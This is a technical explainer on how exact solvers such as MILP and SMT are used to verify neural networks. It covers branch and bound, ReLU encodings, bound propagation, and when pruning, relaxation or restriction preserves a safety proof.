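# When exact solvers make learning systems safer, and when their guarantees fail to carry over

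## What an exact solver proves, and about which problem

An exact solver is a program that finds a proved global optimum for a mathematical model, or decides whether any values satisfy the model's constraints. It does this by checking every possibility or proving that the ones it skips cannot change the answer. Gradient descent, which is used to train neural networks, improves a solution step by step until it reaches a good one, but it doesn't prove that no better solution exists.

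AI safety researchers use exact solvers to prove that no small change to an image flips a classifier's label, to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, and to show that a controller keeps a machine stable. They choose exact solvers when a good guess is not enough. In each case, the solver receives a model that someone wrote down, often after simplifying it so that the solver could finish. The proof holds for that model, and whether it also holds for the system being modelled depends on each simplification.

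### Integer programs and branch and bound

Many of these models are mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which are optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables allow a linear model to include choices. For example, a binary variable, which is either 0 or 1, can represent whether to build a warehouse, as in *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, a primer by the commercial solver maker Gurobi.

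Suppose a site needs 6 units of power. A large generator supplies 4 units and costs 7; a small one supplies 3 units and costs 6. With x large and y small generators, the problem is to

minimise 7x + 6y, subject to 4x + 3y ≥ 6, where x and y are whole numbers and not negative.

Two large generators cost 14, one of each size costs 13, and two small ones cost 12, so the minimum cost is 12. This example is small enough to list every candidate by hand. Public benchmark models have up to 1.4 million variables, and a solver needs branch and bound for those.

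The method starts by dropping the whole-number requirement. This leaves a linear program, which is much easier to solve. Its optimum is at least as good as the true one, because every whole-number solution is still allowed. If the linear program's solution already meets the whole-number requirement, the solver is done. Otherwise it picks a variable with a fractional value, say x = 1.5, and splits the problem into one part with x ≤ 1 and another with x ≥ 2. The split removes the fractional solution and keeps every whole-number one. The search on the generator problem runs as follows.

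| Part of the problem | Optimum without whole numbers | Cost | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | x = 1.5, y = 0 | 10.5 | split on x |
| x ≥ 2 | x = 2, y = 0 | 14 | keep as best solution so far |
| x ≤ 1 | x = 1, y = 2/3 | 11 | split on y |
| x ≤ 1, y = 0 | none | – | close: too little power |
| x ≤ 1, y ≥ 1 | x = 0.75, y = 1 | 11.25 | split on x |
| x = 0, y ≥ 1 | x = 0, y = 2 | 12 | keep as new best solution |
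| x = 1, y ≥ 1 | x = 1, y = 1 | 13 | close: worse than 12 |

Throughout the search, the solver tracks an upper and a lower limit on the optimal cost. The upper limit is the cost of the best whole-number solution found so far, called the incumbent. The lower limit, called the best bound, is the lowest cost among the parts still open or already finished. The difference between the two limits is the gap. After the first split, the incumbent costs 14 and the best bound is 11. At the end both limits are 12, and the gap of zero proves that no cheaper plan exists. Rounding 1.5 up would have missed this plan, because it gives two large generators at a cost of 14.

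Cook (2012) traces branch and bound as a proof system to a 1957 paper by Harry Markowitz and Alan Manne, who described the components but left users to decide how to combine them. Ailsa Land and Alison Doig turned the components into an automatic algorithm in 1960. *A seminal contribution of Ailsa Land and Alison Doig Harcourt* (2023) states that branch and bound remains the only available method for general MILPs.

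Modern solvers also rewrite the model themselves. Before the search, a stage called presolve removes what it can by logical deduction. For example, if x and y are non-negative whole numbers and 2x + 2y ≤ 1, both must be zero, so the solver deletes them. During the search, the solver adds cutting planes, which are extra constraints that remove fractional solutions without removing any whole-number ones. In an example from Gurobi, five binary variables must satisfy 6x₁ + 5x₂ + 7x₃ + 4x₄ + 5x₅ ≤ 15. Since 7 + 4 + 5 = 16, the last three cannot all equal 1, so the solver may add x₃ + x₄ + x₅ ≤ 2.

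SAT and SMT solvers answer a yes-or-no question and need no objective. A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables, such as "(p or q) and (p or not q)", and either returns values that make it true or proves that none exist. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver accepts formulas whose parts are statements about numbers or other data. In a common design, a SAT solver treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and proposes a combination of values. A separate arithmetic procedure then tests whether those inequalities can hold together, and any contradiction goes back into the formula. To verify a property, an engineer uses the solver to search for a violation. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, states that "satisfiable" then means there is a counterexample, a concrete input that violates the property, and "unsatisfiable" means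 there is none.

### From the real system to the reported answer

Several steps separate a real system from the claim that a property holds. Someone first chooses a model of the system, with a range of inputs to consider and coefficients estimated from data. A person or program then reformulates the model, and the solver works on the reformulated version. The solver usually rounds its calculations, and it allows constraints to be violated by up to a small tolerance. It returns a status and a solution, which a person interprets as a fact about the system.

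A solver's status code describes only the model the solver received, not the steps that produced it. In Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes*, OPTIMAL means that the model "was solved to optimality (subject to tolerances)", and INFEASIBLE means that the "model was proven to be infeasible".

Errors in those earlier steps can be large. Dong (2026) points out in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that costs, relevance scores and similarities are usually estimates, but the optimisation treats them as given, so a perfect solver can still make a poor decision when they are biased. Similarly, a search engine that shortlists documents and then chooses among them exactly has found only the optimum of the shortlist. Dong writes that "the reported guarantee must correspond to the part actually solved". A single score for final quality cannot show where an error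 arose. Dong wants benchmarks to list the sources of error separately: wrong coefficients, good candidates lost before the solver ran, the gap left by a relaxation, the solver's own remaining gap, and drift in execution.

Neural network verification usually models the network as a function on real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the deployed network is a different mathematical object, because it rounds and because the order of its operations depends on hardware and software. A proof about the real-valued function therefore may not hold for the deployed network.

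### Kinds of reformulation

Mathematicians have not settled on one definition of a faithful reformulation. Liberti (2008), in *Reformulations in Mathematical Programming*, reviews two candidates. Sherali requires a one-to-one match between the feasible solutions (those that satisfy all constraints) of the two models, which excludes many useful reformulations. Hansen and co-workers require only that an optimal solution of the new model can be converted in polynomial time into an optimal solution of the old one, so the other solutions need not correspond.

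Whether the set of feasible solutions has grown or shrunk matters most when judging a guarantee. In an equivalent reformulation, every feasible solution of either model converts into a feasible solution of the other that is no worse. A relaxation allows everything the original allows, and possibly more. For example, dropping the whole-number requirement from the generator problem lowers the optimal cost from 12 to 10.5. A restriction rules out some of what the original allows. Leaving small generators out of the catalogue, for instance, raises the optimal cost from 12 to 14. In a minimisation problem, a relaxation therefore gives a lower limit on the true optimum and a restriction gives an upper limit. In a maximisation problem, these limits are reversed.

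An approximation without an error bound changes the model by an unknown amount in an unknown direction. Suppose the modeller estimates how much each generator supplies. If the estimate for the large generator is 6 units, one large generator looks sufficient, at a cost of 7. If the estimate for the small generator is 2.9, two small ones look insufficient, and the answer becomes 13. Someone who sees only the estimates can't tell which error has occurred. Liberti warns that solving an approximation may give results arbitrarily far from the optimum, though in practice they tend to be good.

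A proof about a substitute function g can carry over to the true function f if the error between them is bounded. If g stays within ε of f everywhere, proving that g ≥ ε also proves that f ≥ 0. *Distance Geometry and Data Science* (2019) therefore counts approximations among its guarantees if they have a provable bound that tightens as a parameter grows.

### The two-way no-worse criterion

Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RPX*, a paper on checking AI-generated reformulations, give the definition of equivalence a precise form. Let model M have feasible set X and objective f, let model N have feasible set Y and objective g, and let both minimise. The criterion demands two maps:

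- T from X to Y, with g(T(x)) ≤ f(x) for every x in X;
- S from Y to X, with f(S(y)) ≤ g(y) for every y in Y.

T maps every member of X to a member of Y, and S maps every member of Y to a member of X, so the models are either both feasible or both infeasible. N's optimal value is no higher than M's because of T and no lower because of S, so the two are equal. S also turns an optimal solution of N into an optimal solution of M, which matters to anyone who has to act on the answer in the original variables. If only T exists, N still gives a lower bound on M's optimal value, as a relaxation does. If only S exists, N gives an upper bound, as a restriction does.

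Their worked example is a delivery of q units, where q is 0, 1 or 2, that has to cross one link and then another. It costs 1 to open the first link and 2 to open the second. Neither can carry more than 2 units, and every unit that arrives brings in 2. With binary opening decisions a and b, the original model is

minimise a + 2b − 2q, subject to q ≤ 2a and q ≤ 2b.

The rewritten model has one binary variable z for both links:

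minimise 3z − 2q, subject to q ≤ 2z.

The map T keeps q and sets z to 0 if q = 0 and to 1 otherwise. When q = 0, closing both links cannot raise the cost. When q is 1 or 2, the original constraints force a = b = 1, so the cost is the same. The map S keeps q and sets a = b = z. The constraints hold and the cost does not change. Both models reach their optimum of −1 at q = 2 with both links open.

However, the original has six feasible solutions and the rewritten model has four, so they cannot be matched one to one, and Sherali's definition rejects the change. The stricter definition in *FLARE* also rejects it. That definition requires matching objective values for all feasible solutions, up to an increasing rescaling. Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026) chose it because it is easier for a theorem prover to handle, and they acknowledge that it may reject a rewriting that discards only non-optimal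 solutions.

The looser criterion is less useful for safety work because it preserves only what the objective and constraints express. For example, the claim that the two links are always both open or both closed is false in the original model, because the plan a = 1, b = 0 is feasible, though wasteful, when q = 0. Yet every plan recovered from the rewritten model satisfies the claim. An engineer who wants to check such a claim has to write it into the model before the reformulation, so that the two maps must preserve it.

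### Which verdicts carry over

A solver can prove that a system allows no unsafe behaviour by checking a relaxation, which is a larger set that contains every behaviour the system allows. If nothing in the larger set is unsafe, then no allowed behaviour is unsafe. If the solver checks only some of the allowed behaviours, its proof doesn't cover the others, and any of those may be unsafe.

The reverse holds for counterexamples. An unsafe behaviour found in the smaller set is real because it belongs to B, but one found in the larger set may lie outside B and so be a false alarm.

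The same rule applies to the optimal values. Szász and colleagues write the property to verify as f(x) ≥ 0 for every input x in some region, so a verifier can minimise the safety margin f and check the sign of the minimum. If the generator costs were clearances in centimetres between a robot arm and a wall, the true minimum would be 12. If the required clearance is 10 centimetres, the relaxed minimum of 10.5 proves compliance. If it is 11, the relaxation yields a violation that no real motion produces. If it is 13, the arm passes because the restricted model's minimum is 14, although one of the arm's real motions comes within 12 centimetres of the wall.

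| Change to the model | Smallest margin | "Safe" verdict | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| equivalent reformulation | unchanged | carries over | carries over |
| relaxation | same or lower | carries over | may be a false alarm |
| restriction | same or higher | may be false | is real |
| approximation without error bound | unknown | may be false | may be a false alarm |

Relaxations can be chained safely because each set contains the one before. A single restriction among them breaks that inclusion, and the final "safe" verdict then needs a new argument. It also matters which set a change affects. When a solver chooses a design that must withstand every disturbance in a set, enlarging that set leaves fewer designs to choose from. The chosen design is still safe against the original disturbances, but it may cost more than necessary.

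Szász and colleagues consider a verifier that may answer true, false or unknown. In standard terms, it is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "true" is complete, as is one that searches for counterexamples by trial and answers "true" when it finds none.

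Verifiers built on relaxation are typically sound but incomplete. Their bounds enclose the true values, so their proofs are valid, but loose bounds leave them unable to prove some true properties, which *FAME* calls a "don't know" state. Branch and bound recovers completeness by splitting the input region and computing tighter bounds on each piece. Soundness and completeness are relative to the model the solver receives, so if that model is restricted, a correct proof of safety covers only the restricted model.

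### Silent changes

A change to the problem is silent when nothing in the solver's output reveals it. The generator problem has an optimal value of 12 with its whole-number requirement, 10.5 without it, and 14 without small generators. The solver reports the status OPTIMAL in all three cases, because it has no original to compare the changed versions with.

A faulty reformulation can look like a good one. Bai and colleagues note that a missing constraint or a wrongly dropped whole-number requirement may make the model easier to solve, and a shorter solving time is usually what the engineer wanted. Comparing optimal values on a test case reveals the fault only if the fault changes the optimal value in that case. Robbins and colleagues found such a fault in the output of EvoCut, a system in which a language model proposes cutting planes. For the travelling salesman problem, the search for the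 shortest tour through all nodes, EvoCut proposed a constraint that forbids triangles through the first node. This is harmless with four or more nodes, because a triangle is then never a complete tour, but with three nodes it removes the only solution, which is a triangle.

A route planner would notice a constraint that removes too many solutions, because the solver would return INFEASIBLE where a tour plainly exists. In verification, INFEASIBLE is the desired result, since it means that no counterexample exists. The same mistake there produces an unwarranted proof of safety, and the more solutions the constraint removes, the faster the solver finishes.

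## How a neural network becomes a mixed-integer program

A feedforward neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum x through an activation function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), y = max(0, x), which outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A MILP can include the weighted sums directly because they are linear, but the ReLU needs extra work because its slope changes at x = 0.

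### One neuron, one binary variable

Suppose x always lies between a lower bound l below zero and an upper bound u above zero. The standard encoding adds a binary variable z, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is off, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·z, y ≤ x − l·(1 − z).

If z = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0. The second constraint then requires x ≤ 0, and the fourth only requires x ≥ l, which holds anyway. If z = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x gives y = x. The first constraint then requires x ≥ 0, and the third only requires x ≤ u, which also holds anyway. Every x between l and u therefore has exactly one possible output, max(0, x).

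The bounds l and u serve as big-M constants, numbers large enough that each constraint applies for one value of z and is switched off for the other. The encoding is exact if the bounds are valid, meaning that l is no greater than the smallest value x can take over the input set and u is no smaller than the largest, as stated in the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023).

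For a neuron with x in [−2, 3], the last two constraints are y ≤ 3z and y ≤ x + 2(1 − z). At x = −1, choosing z = 1 would require both y ≥ 0 and y ≤ −1, so z must be 0 and the output is 0. At x = 2, choosing z = 0 would require both y ≥ 2 and y ≤ 0, so z must be 1 and the output is 2.

### What a wrong bound does

Setting u to 1 by mistake turns the third constraint into y ≤ z, so y cannot exceed 1. But y ≥ x still has to hold, so the constraints have no solution when x is above 1.

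| x | True output | Model with u = 3 | Model with u = 1 | Model with u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | no solution | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | no solution | 3 |

The real neuron's output reaches 3, but a solver that maximises y in the faulty model returns 1 with the status OPTIMAL. A search for an output above 1.5 ends with INFEASIBLE, which an engineer would read as proof that the neuron never exceeds 1.5. In a full network, x depends on the input image, so the faulty model excludes every image that pushes this neuron above 1, whatever property the engineer is checking. The mistake restricts the model, and the solver gives no warning. Setting l to −1 would likewise exclude every x below −1.

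Setting u too high does no such harm. With u = 10 the model gives the right output everywhere, but it is harder to solve. When branch and bound drops the whole-number requirement on z, the constraints leave a triangle of possible outputs whose upper edge is

y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 1.2 when u = 3 and up to about 1.67 when u = 10. Wider triangles give looser bounds on the optimum, so the solver has to split more often.

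Looser bounds can make solving much slower. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) tests the effect of replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of the two in absolute value. The average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds, although both versions are exact. A tighter encoding keeps one binary variable per neuron but adds many continuous ones. Huchette and colleagues report that it often performs worse than expected, despite its stronger relaxation.

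### Where the bounds come from

The method that needs the least computation is interval propagation, which starts from the range of each network input and works forward one layer at a time. For the upper bound on a weighted sum, it takes the upper end of every range with a positive weight and the lower end of every range with a negative weight. The lower bound uses the opposite ends. The resulting bounds are always valid, but the method doesn't account for neurons sharing inputs.

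The loss appears even in a small network with one input t in [−1, 1] and two neurons, a = max(0, t) and b = max(0, −t). A third neuron in the next layer receives the input a + b − 1.5. Both a and b range over [0, 1], so interval propagation gives [−1.5, 0.5] for that input. But a and b are never both positive. Their sum is |t|, which is at most 1, so the third neuron's input is at most −0.5.

Linear bounds preserve the dependence of a and b on their shared input t. The upper edge of the triangle gives a ≤ (t + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − t)/2. Adding these cancels t and gives an upper bound of 1 on a + b, which is its true maximum. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the method works in larger networks. The method starts from the quantity of interest and works backwards. At each layer it replaces every ReLU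 with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of the ReLU's coefficient, until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the inputs, which is easy to minimise over a box.

The third option is to solve a small optimisation problem for each neuron, once to maximise x and once to minimise it. This is a linear program if the binary variables of earlier layers are relaxed. Keeping them binary makes it a MILP, which returns the exact range but can require computation that grows exponentially with depth. Tjeng and colleagues point out that an engineer can stop such a search early and still get a valid bound, provided the engineer uses the solver's best bound rather than the incumbent, which is the best solution found so far. When the solver maximises x, the incumbent lies at or below the true maximum, so using it as u could repeat the mistake in the table.

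Bounds are also guaranteed only for the inputs they were computed for. Tjeng and colleagues computed theirs for the small region around each test image. When they used bounds for all possible images instead, the average time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, but the proofs remained valid. However, bounds computed for pixel changes of up to 0.1 may be too narrow for changes of up to 0.2, and reusing them could also silently change the program. Bounds taken from the largest value seen in a sample of images may be too narrow as well.

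### Neurons whose sign is fixed

If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active for every input in the set, and y = x. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive for every input in the set, and y = 0. In both cases, one linear equation replaces the four constraints and removes the binary variable. Researchers call such neurons stable. The third neuron in the example above is stable, but interval propagation alone would have left it with a binary variable, because the upper bound it gives, 0.5, is positive.

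If the bounds are valid, this simplification loses nothing, because the removed value of z was impossible. It may not carry over to another image, since a neuron that is stable around one image may be unstable around another.

Therefore, only unstable neurons add to the search. Tjeng and colleagues measured the average number of unstable neurons per test image in classifiers for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

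| Network | ReLUs | Unstable | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits, convolutional, trained with provable bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| digits, convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| digits, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 312 |
| photographs, residual | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 |

The first two networks have the same architecture, and the slowest network is the smallest. Unstable neurons only partly explain the differences in speed, because the solver can also skip a label once the bounds show that it never gets the highest score. This helped with the photograph network.

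The number of unstable neurons depends on the weights, so a developer can reduce it during training. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) penalised wide bounds, unstable neurons and loose relaxations, and cut MILP solving times by up to four orders of magnitude. The resulting network differs from one trained without these penalties, and the proof applies only to the resulting network.

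### The first large MILP verifier

To check a classifier, an engineer writes a single program containing the encoded neurons, the allowed changes to an image, and the condition that some wrong label scores higher than the right one. Any solution is an adversarial example, an altered image that the network misclassifies. If the program is infeasible, none of the allowed changes can produce one. Classifiers usually end with a softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities and isn't piecewise linear. As Huchette and colleagues note, the engineer can leave it out, because the label depends only on the order of the scores and softmax preserves that order.

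MIPVerify, the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built on the Gurobi solver, was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, the leading SMT-based verifier of the time. For the first network in the table, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, it found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust. Projected gradient descent, a strong attack that searches by following gradients, found them for only 4.11%. The best earlier proofs had shown only that the figure was at most 5.82%. Verifying the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

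On the record-size photograph network, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of images, but that network misclassified 73% of unaltered photographs. On the small digit network with 298 unstable neurons, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on about 16% of images, so the share of images with an adversarial example could only be narrowed to between 14.4% and 30.8%.

### How the leading verifiers work in 2026

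Today's strongest verifiers keep branch and bound but mostly replace the general-purpose solver inside it. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural controllers, describes the common design, in which the verifier computes linear bounds for each subproblem instead of solving a linear program. The verifier splits either the input region or an unstable neuron. Splitting a neuron into its active and inactive cases is the same as branching on its binary variable z. The neuron is linear in each case, so the triangle relaxation is unnecessary for that neuron.

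Bound propagation gives looser bounds than a linear program with the same constraints, but it runs on graphics processors and handles many parts of the problem at once. Zhang and colleagues report that it is two to three orders of magnitude faster than an off-the-shelf solver.

Plain bound propagation treats each neuron separately, so the condition x ≥ 0 from a split may not tighten any bounds. β-CROWN attaches a non-negative multiplier to each such condition and tunes the multipliers by gradient steps. Any non-negative values give a valid bound, so poor tuning only makes the bound looser.

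*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes the teams' own descriptions of their tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound and uses a MILP formulation only for smaller networks. Vibecheck, which came second, uses several techniques, including MILP solving and its own branch and bound on graphics processors. PyRAT, which came third, splits on inputs for small problems and on neurons for larger ReLU networks.

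General solvers can still help specialised verifiers. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a MILP solver's cutting planes let it quickly solve some instances, sometimes without any branching, on which the specialised verifiers timed out. They therefore turned off branching in the MILP solver, used it to generate cuts on CPUs, and fed these into bound propagation on GPUs. On one hard benchmark, this method verified twice as many instances as the best tool of the 2021 competition.

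Another hybrid, *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026), encodes a ReLU with input x and output y without a binary variable. It writes x = p − q and y = p, where p and q are non-negative and p·q = 0. This encoding is also exact, because p or q must be zero. But the product p·q is nonlinear, and the solver finds only local optima. These can reveal a counterexample but can't prove that none exists, so *E-Globe* uses β-CROWN for the proofs.

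### Fewer binary variables, and a limit

Some unstable neurons don't need a binary variable either. Suppose the solver minimises an output to which a neuron in the last hidden layer contributes with a positive weight. Minimisation pushes y down until it reaches the larger of 0 and x, so the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x give y = max(0, x) without z. With a negative weight, minimisation pushes y up, and the constraints containing z are needed to stop it at max(0, x). When the solver maximises the output, z is needed for positive weights instead of negative ones.

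*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) uses this to halve the number of binary variables in the last hidden layer when computing both ends of an output's range. The verifier temporarily treats each earlier layer as the last one, computes tight bounds for it and passes them on. It cut verification time by up to 58% compared with MIPVerify and 67% compared with β-CROWN.

*Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira, 2026) studies networks whose weights after the first layer are all non-negative. When a program minimises the output of such a network, the constraints that describe the network are exact without binary variables. If overstating the output would improve the solution elsewhere in the program, the same constraints are only a relaxation.

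Xu and colleagues prove that the earlier layers of general networks allow no such reduction if P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient algorithm. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output, so if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can settle every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. This limit concerns the worst case, and particular networks, such as the digit classifiers, can be much easier to verify.

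### Sigmoid, softmax and attention

The encoding is exact because the ReLU is made of straight pieces. A MILP can only approximate the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), because it is a smooth curve.

The sigmoid rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to about 0.881 at x = 2, and the straight line between these two points is 0.5 + 0.190x. An engineer who replaces the curve with this line can "prove" that the output stays below 0.7 for all x from 0 to 1, because the line reaches only 0.690 at x = 1. The sigmoid's true value there is 0.731. Between the two points, the curve lies at most 0.041 above the line and never below it, so the engineer can instead let y take any value from the line up to 0.041 above it. This band is a relaxation because it contains the whole curve, so a "safe" verdict for the band also holds for the sigmoid, and the false claim about 0.7 can no longer be proved.

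Transformers, the networks behind large language models, are harder to encode. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes their self-attention layers as mainly two matrix multiplications and a softmax. The first multiplication produces scores, the softmax turns these into positive weights that sum to 1, and the second multiplication applies the weights. Both factors in each product depend on the input, so even the multiplications aren't linear. The encoding must also include this softmax because it sits inside the network, where its values matter and not just their order.

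*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) bounded the exponentials, sums, divisions and products one after another. Each step is sound but adds slack. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) gave tighter bounds for the softmax as a whole and certified more inputs, but left tight bounds for the products to future work.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) computes the exact minimum of any weighted sum of softmax outputs, given a range for each score. If all scores but one stay fixed, changing that one moves the sum in a single direction, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its range. No sound method that uses only these ranges can give a better bound. The result is still a relaxation of the attention layer, because it lets the scores vary independently although they all come from the same input.

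Branch and bound can tighten these relaxations too, and α,β-CROWN supports it for general nonlinear functions. One split makes a ReLU linear, but the pieces of a curve stay curved however many times the verifier splits them, so a property that holds with almost no margin may stay undecided. The networks used to test verifiers are also small. Those in the competition's vision-transformer benchmark have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters.

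## Pruning the network or the program before solving

Engineers use "pruning" for two different changes. Pruning a network removes weights or neurons, which gives the solver a smaller network to check. Pruning a program removes variables or candidate solutions from the optimisation problem without changing the system it describes. Both make the solver faster, but the resulting proof may not apply to the original network or the full problem.

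### Verifying one network and deploying another

A developer can shrink a network by deleting small weights or whole neurons, merging neurons, or storing the weights with fewer bits. Software that converts a network between file formats may also fold layers together. If one layer computes 2x + 1 and the next multiplies by 3 and subtracts 2, the converter can replace both with 6x + 1. Folding leaves the function unchanged apart from rounding, but the other changes usually alter the outputs.

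If the developer verifies a pruned network and deploys that same network, the proof applies to the network in use, although pruning may have made it less accurate. If the original is too large for the solver, and the developer verifies a pruned copy but deploys the original, the proof may not hold for the deployed network.

Suppose the solver proves that, for every allowed change to an image, the pruned network scores the right label at least 0.3 above any other. Suppose also that each of the original network's scores can differ from the pruned network's by up to 0.5. If the pruned network scores the right label 2.3 and a wrong one 2.0, the original could score them 1.8 and 2.5 and pick the wrong label. The proof therefore guarantees only that the original's margin is at least 0.3 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.7.

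*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if pruning changes no score by more than τ, a robustness proof for the pruned network carries over to the original when the margin exceeds 2τ. The factor of 2 appears because the margin is the difference between two scores, and one can fall while the other rises. A margin of 0.3 is therefore enough if τ is below 0.15. If the pruned network's worst margin is −2τ or lower, the original isn't robust either. With τ = 0.5, a worst margin between −1 and 1 doesn't settle whether the original is robust.

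The bound τ has to hold for every input in the region, so the largest difference seen on a set of test images is not a valid bound. The rule also applies in reverse, when a developer verifies the original network and then compresses it to fit a small device.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

Finding τ by bounding each network's outputs separately and subtracting gives very loose results. For example, if a neuron computes x in the original network and 0.9x in the pruned one, with x between 0 and 10, the separate ranges are [0, 10] and [0, 9]. Subtracting them allows a difference anywhere from −9 to 10, but the true difference is 0.1x, which is at most 1.

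In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) track the difference between two networks layer by layer. They tested their tool, VeryDiff, on pruned networks for aircraft collision avoidance. It proved that the outputs stayed within the chosen tolerance for 150 queries and found inputs that exceeded it for 153. The general verifier α,β-CROWN proved 121 queries and found counterexamples for 150. On digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved more queries than α,β-CROWN (352 against 175) but found fewer counterexamples (62 against 110). The share of failures depends on the tolerances in the benchmark, but it is too high to assume that a pruned network stays close to its original.

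A pruned network can assign a different label even when its scores are close to the original's. If the original scores two labels 2.00 and 1.99 and the pruned network scores them 1.99 and 2.00, each score changes by only 0.01, but the label changes. Teuber and colleagues note that pruning always changes some labels, so identical labels usually can't be proved over a large input region. They instead try to prove identical labels wherever the original is confident. If its softmax gives a label a probability of at least δ, that label's score exceeds every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). At 90% confidence this gap is about 2.2, so by the 2τ rule the pruned network must agree if no score differs by more than 1. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved this kind of agreement for 77 queries and α,β-CROWN for 18.

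Storing weights with fewer bits raises the same problem. *QEBVerif* (2022) bounds the resulting output error, and in its tests on a digit classifier, using fewer bits increased the error and reduced robustness. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) handles both pruning and reduced precision, but its certificates hold with a chosen level of confidence and not in the worst case. That may be fine for random sensor noise, but it is weaker against an attacker who searches for the exceptions. *MUC-G4* (2025) uses the proof for the original network to guide a new proof for the compressed one, which avoids comparing the two networks.

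### Merging neurons so that the error has a known direction

A developer doesn't need to know how much the small network's output differs from the original's if the difference is always in the safe direction. Suppose the property is that an output never exceeds some limit. If the small network's output is never below the original's, a proof for the small network also covers the original.

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) builds such networks by merging neurons. It first splits each neuron into as many as four copies, so that each copy's outgoing weights share one sign and increasing its value either only raises or only lowers the output. Copies can merge only if they have the same weight sign and the same effect on the output. The merged neuron takes the largest incoming weight from each input if increasing its value raises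 the output, and the smallest if increasing it lowers the output. Its outgoing weight is the sum of the old ones.

Suppose three ReLU neurons take inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and their outputs add up to y. The goal is to prove that y never exceeds 10.

| Network | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| original | max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) + max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) + max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) | 7 |
| all three merged | 3·max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) | 12 |
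| first neuron split off again | max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) + 2·max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) | 9 |

The fully merged network reaches 12 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, which exceeds the claimed bound, but the original gives only 7 for that input, so the counterexample is spurious. The program uses it to decide which part of the merging to undo. At this input the first neuron has the value 1 and the merged neuron 4, the largest mismatch of the three, so the program splits off the first neuron. The new network has two neurons instead of three and never exceeds 9, which proves the claim for the original. If the claim had been that y never exceeds 6, the first counterexample would have been real.

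The construction relies on nonnegative inputs, such as the outputs of an earlier ReLU layer. If an input were negative, the larger weight would give the smaller product, and the merged neuron's output could fall below the outputs of the neurons it replaced.

The loop always ends if the underlying verifier does, because enough splitting restores the original network. Elboher and colleagues added it to Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, and tested the combination on collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons. It solved 58 of 90 queries within 20 hours each, against 35 for Marabou alone. On 900 robustness queries it solved fewer than Marabou alone, 805 against 893, but the median time on queries that both solved fell from 15 seconds to 0.026. Merging helps when a coarse network can settle the query; otherwise the program spends its time on refinement. Merging can also change the output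 substantially. In an example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), the original network outputs −6, the merged network outputs 6, and a partly refined one outputs 1.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons that have similar ranges and replaces their values with an interval that contains them all. If the smaller network has no violation, the original has none either. The ranges depend on the input set, so the merged network is valid only for that set.

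### Deleting candidates from the program

Deleting candidates or fixing variables restricts the problem. Li and Hai (2026) prove in *CASP* that such a restriction can never lower the optimum of a minimisation problem. The optimum stays the same exactly when at least one optimal plan remains.

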